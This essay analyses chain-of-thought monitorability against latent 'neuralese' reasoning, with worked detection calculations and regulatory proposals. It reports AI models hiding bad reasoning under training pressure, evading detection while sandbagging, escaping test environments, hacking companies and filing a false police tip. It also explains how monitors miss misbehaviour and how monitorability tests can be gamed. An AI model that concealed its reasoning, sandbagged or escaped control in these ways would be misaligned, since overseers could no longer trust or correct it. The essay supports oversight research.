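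A reply to Hubinger gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that repeating a training run is extremely expensive, so a company would be tempted to try a cheap repair instead. The second is that the evidence could arrive late, because a latent design might at first change only how quickly hidden reasoning improves. In an invented example, a model can do four minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning, and that time doubles each generation with ordinary designs but grows by a factor of 2.5 with loops. After one generation, the times are 8 and 10 minutes, a gap that a noisy test could easily miss. After three, they are 32 and about 62 minutes, but by then the company may have built its tools, chips and later models around loops.

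Converting models costs money in either direction, whether from text to latent reasoning or back. But a company that stays with text can still switch once decoders have been shown to work, and this is easier than returning to text after switching now and finding that decoders don't improve.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how good a decoder would have to be. All the numbers in it are invented.

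Suppose that when a model misbehaves, the bad reasoning appears in its text 70 percent of the time, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those cases. The monitor then detects 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of misbehaviour. A monitor of latent states has to detect 63 percent to match it. This is true even if the answer depends entirely on the latent state, because that dependence means the bad reasoning is in the state but doesn't make it easier to detect.

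Now suppose that the model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are bad. The monitor flags 63 of them and passes the other 37 along with 9,900 good runs. The chance that a run with a clean reading is bad is therefore:

37 ÷ (37 + 9,900) ≈ 0.37%

An overseer who can't read the state has learned nothing from it, so the chance stays at 1 percent.

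The comparison is fair only if the two monitors also have the same false-alarm rate. If the text monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of good runs, it raises 495 false alarms and 63 real ones. A decoder that detects 80 percent of misbehaviour but wrongly flags 20 percent of good runs raises 1,980 false alarms and 80 real ones. Staff with time to review only 558 alarms could check all of the text monitor's alarms and find all 63 real ones. If they picked 558 of the decoder's alarms at random, they would find about 22 real ones.

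**If models learn to omit bad reasoning.** The text monitor's advantage shrinks as less of the bad reasoning appears in the text:

| Bad reasoning that appears in the text | Misbehaviour detected | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 0.37% |
| 40% | 36% | 0.64% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.91% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00% |

In the bottom row, an overseer learns no more from clean text than from an unreadable state, and any working decoder would be better. An average can also hide the most serious cases. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad runs are careless shortcuts, which appear in the text 85 percent of the time, and 20 are deliberate plots, which appear 10 percent of the time. The average is still 70 percent, but the monitor catches about 61 of the 80 shortcuts and only about two of the 20 plots.

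If a second monitor that sees only actions catches half of all misbehaviour, 50 of the 100 bad runs go undetected when the model's state is unreadable. With readable text, the text monitor misses 37 runs. If the two monitors fail independently, the action monitor catches half of those, leaving 18 or 19 undetected. Readable text therefore adds about 31 percentage points of detection, compared with 63 without the action monitor.

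The two monitors' failures may not be independent. The text monitor adds 13 points if the action monitor catches only cases that the text monitor also catches, and 50 if the action monitor catches everything that the text monitor misses. Baker and colleagues measured a gain of 35 points, but on cheating that was easy to spot.

Each monitor can also make the other more effective. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that a model could misbehave in an obvious way that took little thought if nobody watched its actions, or carefully work out how to act without attracting attention if nobody read its reasoning. With both monitors in place, it has to misbehave subtly without writing down how to avoid detection, so the combined detection rate could be higher than the separate rates suggest.

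**Readers may trust clean text too much.** If clean text persuades the developer to stop monitoring actions, 37 bad runs get through. That is twice as many as with both monitors, but still fewer than the 50 that get through with an unreadable state and an action monitor. If the model learns to omit more, so that only 40 percent of its bad reasoning appears in the text, 64 get through, and the developer would have been safer with the unreadable state and the action monitor. More generally, dropping one check because of another lets more bad runs through whenever the remaining check catches less than the dropped one did.

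A clean reading can also lead the developer to trust the model with work in which misbehaviour would do more damage. The reading cuts the chance of misbehaviour from 1 to 0.37 percent, a factor of about 2.7. If misbehaviour in the new work would do three times as much damage, the expected damage is higher than before.

False assurance can make readable text worse than no text, but only if the text has become unreliable and people still trust it. Developers can guard against this by measuring how often text monitors miss known misbehaviour and by keeping their other checks.

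So far the text model has had no decoder. This is unfair to it, because better decoders would probably help with both kinds of model, as *Reflections on Neuralese* also argues. Suppose a decoder independently catches 40 percent of misbehaviour in the text model. Since the text alone misses 37 percent, text and decoder together catch 1 − 0.37 × 0.6 ≈ 78 percent. A decoder for the latent model would then have to catch 78 percent by itself to match them.

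### What does causal dependence add?

When nobody can read the state, the answer's causal dependence on it doesn't help detect misbehaviour. The chance of misbehaviour is 1 percent both before and after an overseer looks at the state, however much the answer depends on it.

Binding but opaque reasoning may still give the developer some control. If a model needs many loops to plan an attack, limiting the loops could prevent it from planning one. But the limit would also remove harmless abilities that need as many loops, and it wouldn't reveal what the model was trying to do.

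Schulz's safety argument has two parts. The first is that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its reasoning, and the second is that a monitor would notice dangerous reasoning. Dependence supports the first part, and a developer could make that case about loops as well as about text. But the second part doesn't hold for loops, because no monitor can notice dangerous reasoning in an unreadable state.

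A model's dependence on its latent state becomes useful for monitoring when someone can read that state. In the worked example, text monitoring fails mainly because 30 percent of the bad reasoning never appears in the text. If the misbehaviour has to pass through the latent state, the model can't leave it out in the same way. A decoder that catches 90 percent of the bad reasoning present there would detect 90 percent of misbehaviour instead of 63 percent, and a clean reading would lower the chance of misbehaviour from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

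That calculation assumes the decoder covers every part of the state where bad reasoning could occur. Current decoders don't, and the gaps reduce detection just as omissions do in text. If the decoder covers the relevant reasoning only 60 percent of the time, detection drops to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent, below the text monitor's 63 percent.

Dependence also lets researchers check a reading by tracing or changing the state. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recounts a case in which Claude Opus reported an answer of 491 without mentioning that a software tool had given it a different number. The decoder's description indicated that the model had worked out its own answer beforehand and was relying on that, though nothing in the reply hinted at it. A separate analysis that traced the internal features behind the output supported the decoder's description. The decoder also produced references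 to deception, but only at the wrong number, not in the words before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch afterwards and hadn't planned to mislead anyone. Dubach leans towards agreeing but isn't certain.

Researchers could do this because an ordinary model's output already depends on its internal states. Latent reasoning moves steps that a model might have written down into those states, where people need a decoder to find them. This would improve oversight only if people could recover more from the latent steps with a decoder than they could from an equally capable model that writes out its reasoning, using both the text and a decoder.

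## What should developers and regulators prefer?

Developers should keep the reasoning of their most capable models in text until decoders for latent reasoning work at least as well as reading text does today. Regulators should first require verified information about how models reason and how often monitors catch them misbehaving, then set a minimum level of monitorability for every architecture. A ban on latent reasoning would be harder to define and might stay in force after decoders made it unnecessary.

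Korbak is cautious about most rules of this sort. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he said that most policies on the subject involve complex trade-offs. He saw no significant downside in measuring monitorability and using the results to decide what to train and release, as the 2025 statement recommends. Regulators have a wider choice:

| Policy | What developers could build | How to check compliance | How it could fail | Cost if latent reasoning became readable |
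|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Anything | Nothing to check | Competition pushes developers towards unreadable designs | None |
| Disclosure | Anything they are willing to report | Outside experts verify the reports | Vague or selective reports | Low |
| Limit on opaque serial depth | Any model below the limit, including one with a few loops | Calculate the depth from the design | Better training fits more reasoning into the same depth | High, unless decoded states count as readable |
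| Required level of monitorability | Any design that passes the tests | Outside testers see how much known misbehaviour a monitor catches | Developers train for the tests, or models recognise them | Low, because decoders would help models pass |
| Ban on extended latent reasoning | Models that do their long reasoning in text | Inspect the design | Disputes over "extended", and private codes in text | Highest, because lawmakers would first have to lift the ban |

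### What companies have promised

Without restrictions, each developer decides how much monitorability to give up. Developers have some reasons of their own to keep it. Readable reasoning helps engineers find faults, and Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

According to The Stack, OpenAI also publicly committed when it released Astra that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Pachocki adds that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

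The commitment doesn't specify the limit or who decides when OpenAI has reached it. It also refers to monitoring in general. A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, so OpenAI could keep the commitment while the written reasoning became much less informative.

The exception for new evidence of alignment makes sense in principle, since a model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring, but much of the evidence of good behaviour comes from monitors. In an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of them. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 percent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 percent. A drop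 that large is unlikely if the monitor also reads actions, but a count of flags can't rule it out. To justify weaker monitoring, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the same problem across the whole industry: models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor, and nobody knows who is responsible for balancing the two.

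Anthropic and Google DeepMind also discuss monitorability in their system cards, as Korbak noted in his talk. Google DeepMind researchers also developed the measure of opaque serial depth. Reporting a decline in monitorability lets outsiders object to it, but a company can report one without promising to stop. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is stricter, because it prohibits them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026).

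### Why one company's restraint may not hold

Latent reasoning can save a lot of money. Kahn reports that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. Agents that exchange vectors instead of messages might save even more. Scribner cites a July 2026 experiment in which such agents finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text, produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens, and were up to 14.6 percent more accurate.

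The developer keeps these savings, but if its agents get out of control, others bear part of the damage, as Hugging Face did in July. Suppose that switching to latent reasoning saves a company $2 billion a year and adds $3 billion to the expected damage from its agents, of which the company would pay $1 billion. The company gains $1 billion, while society as a whole loses $1 billion. If a rival switches first and cuts its prices, a company that stays with text also loses customers, without making the rival's agents any easier to monitor. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thinks the industry has created a system that nobody inside it controls or feels fully accountable for (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

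A false rumour that a rival has switched could have the same effect. After the first reports about Astra, Pachocki said he wanted to prevent this kind of race.

Several people responded by calling for a shared standard. Korbak wrote that he would love the leading laboratories to commit to never training a large recurrent model, or any other model that people can't monitor. Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 statement, wanted several laboratories to adopt a commitment or standard to avoid neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, urged Pachocki to take on the job of establishing an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Kokotajlo thought this would take careful technical specifications as well as political will.

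Competition law may be an obstacle to joint commitments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*, a podcast host said that antitrust worries had discouraged both OpenAI and Anthropic from making them. The host thought companies treat legal advice as more binding than it is. A legal requirement would reduce the problem, because companies would be following a rule rather than making a deal with competitors.

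Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had joined OpenAI, said people in the dispute were arguing about a technical question with almost no facts. He compared them to investors who have to work out a company's finances from angry posts instead of audited accounts. He wanted laws that would let independent, safety-minded experts examine the architectures that laboratories choose and report candidly to the government and the public.

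Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, agreed, but said that until such audits exist, people will have to rely on shouting online. About four hours after the story broke, the shouting got Pachocki to disclose that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But outsiders couldn't check this, which is why Ball's audits would be better.

### What Redwood Research wants companies to disclose

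A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed a disclosure system that would supply many of the missing facts. Companies could choose any architecture but would have to report three things.

The first is how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Companies would report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include prototypes used only internally, because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage than after building a product around it.

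An outside evaluator would verify the figures but might not need to see the designs. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the evaluator if the company is misreporting. The company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated the same way. Outsiders could learn a lot about the model's potential for latent reasoning from a figure like "three times as deep as Gemma", but very little about how to build the model.

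Measuring depth alone can miss communication between agents. For example, one agent could pass part of its cache of earlier calculations to another. This might add little depth but still transmit information that no person can read. Redwood therefore wants companies to say whether their agents use vectors to communicate or to store shared memories.

Companies could also compare a model's no-CoT capability with its overall capability. Suppose past improvements of 5 points in overall capability usually came with 5 points in no-CoT capability, but a new training method adds 5 points overall and 15 without CoT. The comparison would show that the method disproportionately improved unwritten reasoning, which a report on depth would miss if the architecture stayed the same.

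Under the second part of the proposal, companies would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check whether each company had described its evidence accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth.

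Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could reduce monitorability, what evidence would show that a particular design doesn't, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The company would also say roughly how much it is investing in such designs, for example as a share of its research computing.

Under this system, outsiders could have known Astra's approximate depth before its release and checked OpenAI's decision against a policy written in advance. They would have had less reason to panic, and OpenAI would have found it harder to change the limit afterwards.

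Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worries that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up and so speeds up the spread of powerful AI. Reporting a depth ratio seems unlikely to help them much, but a detailed account of which architectures a company is investing in might.

The larger weakness is that disclosure doesn't stop a company from making its models harder to monitor. It could publish a policy that gives monitorability almost no weight, follow it exactly, and report every decline on time. Disclosure is still a good place to start, because every stricter policy needs the same information.

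### Limiting depth

A limit on opaque serial depth would be the simplest binding rule to check, since engineers can calculate depth from a model's design before training it. A regulator might set the limit at twice the depth of GPT-4. That would allow a model with a few loops but exclude one that loops 32 times, as Huginn does, unless it had very few other layers.

But if Pachocki's statement is right, Astra would have met this limit despite its large gain in no-CoT capability. A limit low enough to prevent such a gain might also exclude ordinary models with many layers, and better training could still increase what a model can do within the limit.

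The rule would also have to specify what counts as one model. Suppose ten agents each have a depth of 5,000 and pass vectors from one to the next. Each would meet a limit of 10,000, but together they could carry out an unreadable chain of 50,000 steps. Redwood suggests companies could report the depth of the whole computation in such cases. The number of loops can also change after training, so an inspector would need to check the highest setting the company uses.

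If decoders became reliable, a strict depth limit would block designs whose reasoning people could by then read. Lawmakers could avoid this by restarting the depth count wherever a decoder has passed agreed tests. The tests would then matter more than the depth, which is a reason to use depth mainly to decide which models need closer examination.

### Requiring a level of monitorability

Requiring a minimum level of monitorability directly addresses what regulators care about. For example, a monitor might have to catch at least 90 percent of serious misbehaviour in a set of secret tests, while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of ordinary runs. The developer could meet this requirement with written reasoning, a decoder, records of actions or a combination. Looped and ordinary models could each pass or fail, depending on how well people could monitor them.

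Such a rule could build on the evaluations and score in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. But these were designed to track changes in monitorability, and a test becomes less reliable when a company's right to sell a model depends on the result.

A developer whose design falls short of the required score can still pass by training several versions and submitting the one that scores best. Suppose the required score is 0.70 and the design's true score is 0.65, but results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single version has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer trains ten, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Testers can prevent much of this by retesting the chosen version on new tasks.

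Training a model to do well on the tests is more dangerous. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them. A monitor that caught almost all misbehaviour in tests the developer had prepared for might then catch little in real use. Outside testers should therefore keep some tasks and monitors secret, and developers should report any training that put pressure on the model's reasoning.

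The model may also interfere with testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without revealing it, Astra often escaped detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if Astra tried this covertly. A capable model might also behave well during the test, so a pass would be strong evidence only if testers could get the model to make a real effort to misbehave.

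These problems make a required level of monitorability hard to enforce today, but they come mostly from the difficulty of measuring monitorability. A depth limit avoids them only because it doesn't measure monitorability. Of the binding rules, a required level would also adapt best to progress in reading latent states, because a developer could use a good decoder to meet it.

### Banning extended latent reasoning

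A ban would be the clearest way to prevent a race, and it wouldn't rely on tests that a model might detect. It could also take effect before a company spends billions of dollars on a design it would be reluctant to abandon.

Deciding what to ban is difficult. According to *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), Microsoft's definition of neuralese covers reasoning or communication that people can't see or understand. Taken literally, this would include much of what happens inside any language model. Korbak's proposed commitment would exclude large recurrent models, but he also said that no laboratory had yet trained one, although Astra reportedly uses loops. Even people who want a firm line seem to allow a little recurrence, so they would need to say how much.

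Any ban should also cover only the most capable models, so that research on smaller ones can continue. Scientists have learned most of what they know about reading latent reasoning from small open models such as Huginn, Ouro and Coconut. Prohibiting these would do little for safety and would make decoders harder to develop.

Developers could obey a ban on latent reasoning and still end up with text that people misunderstand. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents began calling the objects "red" or "green", although they had no information about colour. In later rounds of a follow-up, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for agents from different groups. Each group had given ordinary words its own meanings,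 so an outsider who read them literally would have misunderstood, even though the agents weren't hiding anything.

The ban's greatest drawback is that, if decoders succeeded, developers would have to persuade lawmakers to repeal what people had come to see as a basic safety rule. A ban that expired after two years unless renewed would reduce this problem, but it would also encourage companies to prepare latent models for when it ended.

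### What developers must tell the EU

The EU already requires some reporting. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, or show that they comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them.

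Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The 2025 statement called for developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin writes that the code turns this request into a filing with the AI Office. Outside researchers may not see that filing, so it would only partly achieve what Redwood wants.

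The code doesn't require readable reasoning. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one example of a suitable safety measure, along with filtering training data and giving people access to a model in stages. But the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that developers will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with less advanced ones. A regulator could therefore argue that a company that gives up readable reasoning must replace it with something equally good. That would come close to requiring a certain level of monitorability, although the code sets no figure.

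The Stack points to another part of the Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems that keep logs so that people can monitor risks. This wouldn't settle the matter either, because a log of actions doesn't show the reasons for them.

### Accountability after an incident

Legal scholars also want readable reasoning for the sake of accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They point out that the Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents. OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies. Anthropic's agents ran commands on other people's servers and sent a false tip to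 a real police department.

The false tip shows why the agent's reasoning might matter. If the agent thought the police website was part of a test, the people who set up the test may be at fault. If it knew the site was real but followed a badly worded instruction, whoever wrote the instruction may be at fault. If it submitted the tip because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever the consequences, the people who trained the model may be at fault. If the only record is of the submission, each of them could blame the others.

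Accountability doesn't always require an explanation of this kind. A law could make the developer pay for any damage its agents cause, whatever their reasons, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without anyone knowing what the dog was thinking. That would give developers an incentive to prevent harm and work equally well for latent models. But it wouldn't show them how to prevent the next incident, and compensation may be of little use after a very large disaster.

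Readable reasoning also helps investigators only if someone keeps it. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents, but not to preserve particular evidence or investigate in a particular way. A duty to keep transcripts for a fixed period would be a modest addition to any of the five policies. Investigators would still have to compare the transcripts with other records.

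### More autonomy only with better monitoring

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft proposed making the ability to monitor advanced agents a condition for giving them more autonomy in AI research and development, according to Baronchelli. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments set limits in stages. AI could help with research that people direct, but would face stronger safeguards as it became more autonomous and capable. Microsoft also wants governments to test the most advanced models before release.

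The required level of monitoring should rise with an agent's autonomy. Suppose a monitor catches 63 percent of an agent's misbehaviour, and a researcher who checks each step catches 80 percent of the rest. Together they catch 1 − 0.37 × 0.2, or about 93 percent. If the company lets the agent work overnight with nobody checking, the monitor has to catch 93 percent by itself to provide the same protection. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues that the same small amount of misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, so a level of monitoring that is enough for one model may not be enough for the next.

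Varying the required level of monitoring by use has an advantage over setting a single level for all uses, because a company could still use a poorly monitored model to suggest experiments to its staff, but not to train the model's successor. But an inspector would have to check what the company does with the model as well as the model itself, which is harder when the work is internal. The company could also get around the rule by nominally putting a person in charge who approves hundreds of actions an hour without reading them.

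Besides readable reasoning, Microsoft wants each agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and permission to do only what its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. An externally controlled brake could stop the most consequential systems. These measures would also help with latent models, and would still work if a readable model's text misrepresented its reasoning.

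Microsoft's warning is less well supported than its proposal. Scribner notes that Smith didn't identify which agents are beginning to communicate in neuralese or say how common this is. Public evidence of such communication comes from controlled experiments.

### Could rules that favour text backfire?

The most serious objection to rules that require readable reasoning is that they might preserve only the appearance of oversight and delay work on effective oversight. A company subject to these rules will spend money keeping its models' reasoning readable. Its models may pass every test while more of their important reasoning happens internally, outside the readable text, and the company may see little reason to develop tools that could detect it.

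The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives this objection some support. Henry (2026) complains in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators had to rely mostly on what the agents wrote about themselves. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. Henry supports monitoring written reasoning but thinks people shouldn't confuse it with reading what a model computes. As far as the published reports show, nobody tried to read this model's internal states.

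Better priorities alone might not have changed that. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Hugging Face incident involved all three, so if the investigators had ignored the text, they would have had little else to rely on.

Still, the objection is a good reason to write rules that reward progress on decoders. A company gets no credit for building a decoder if a requirement counts only written reasoning. If the requirement counted any reliable evidence, the company could use a decoder to make up for text that has become less informative. Pachocki says OpenAI is already trying to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal states. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers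 keep their current means of oversight and invest in newer ones as fallbacks.

Regulators could also require developers to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident. Researchers can recompute an ordinary transformer's internal states from the model and the full transcript, so they could later apply decoders that didn't exist at the time of the incident. For a model that starts from random noise, as Huginn does, developers would also need to keep a record of that noise. This material would take up far less space than a record of every internal state, and it would give researchers real misbehaviour on which to test their tools.

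The rules would then need to say when a developer may give up readable text. A decoder should first have to provide the level of protection that the model's use requires, even if text monitors have become so poor that a weaker decoder would beat them. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that monitors based on internal states would match or beat text monitors in every respect within a year. Greenblatt replied that this could happen just because text had lost nearly all its value. If a text monitor now catches 63 percent of misbehaviour but later catches only 20 percent, a decoder that catches 25 percent would beat it, but oversight would still be much worse than before.
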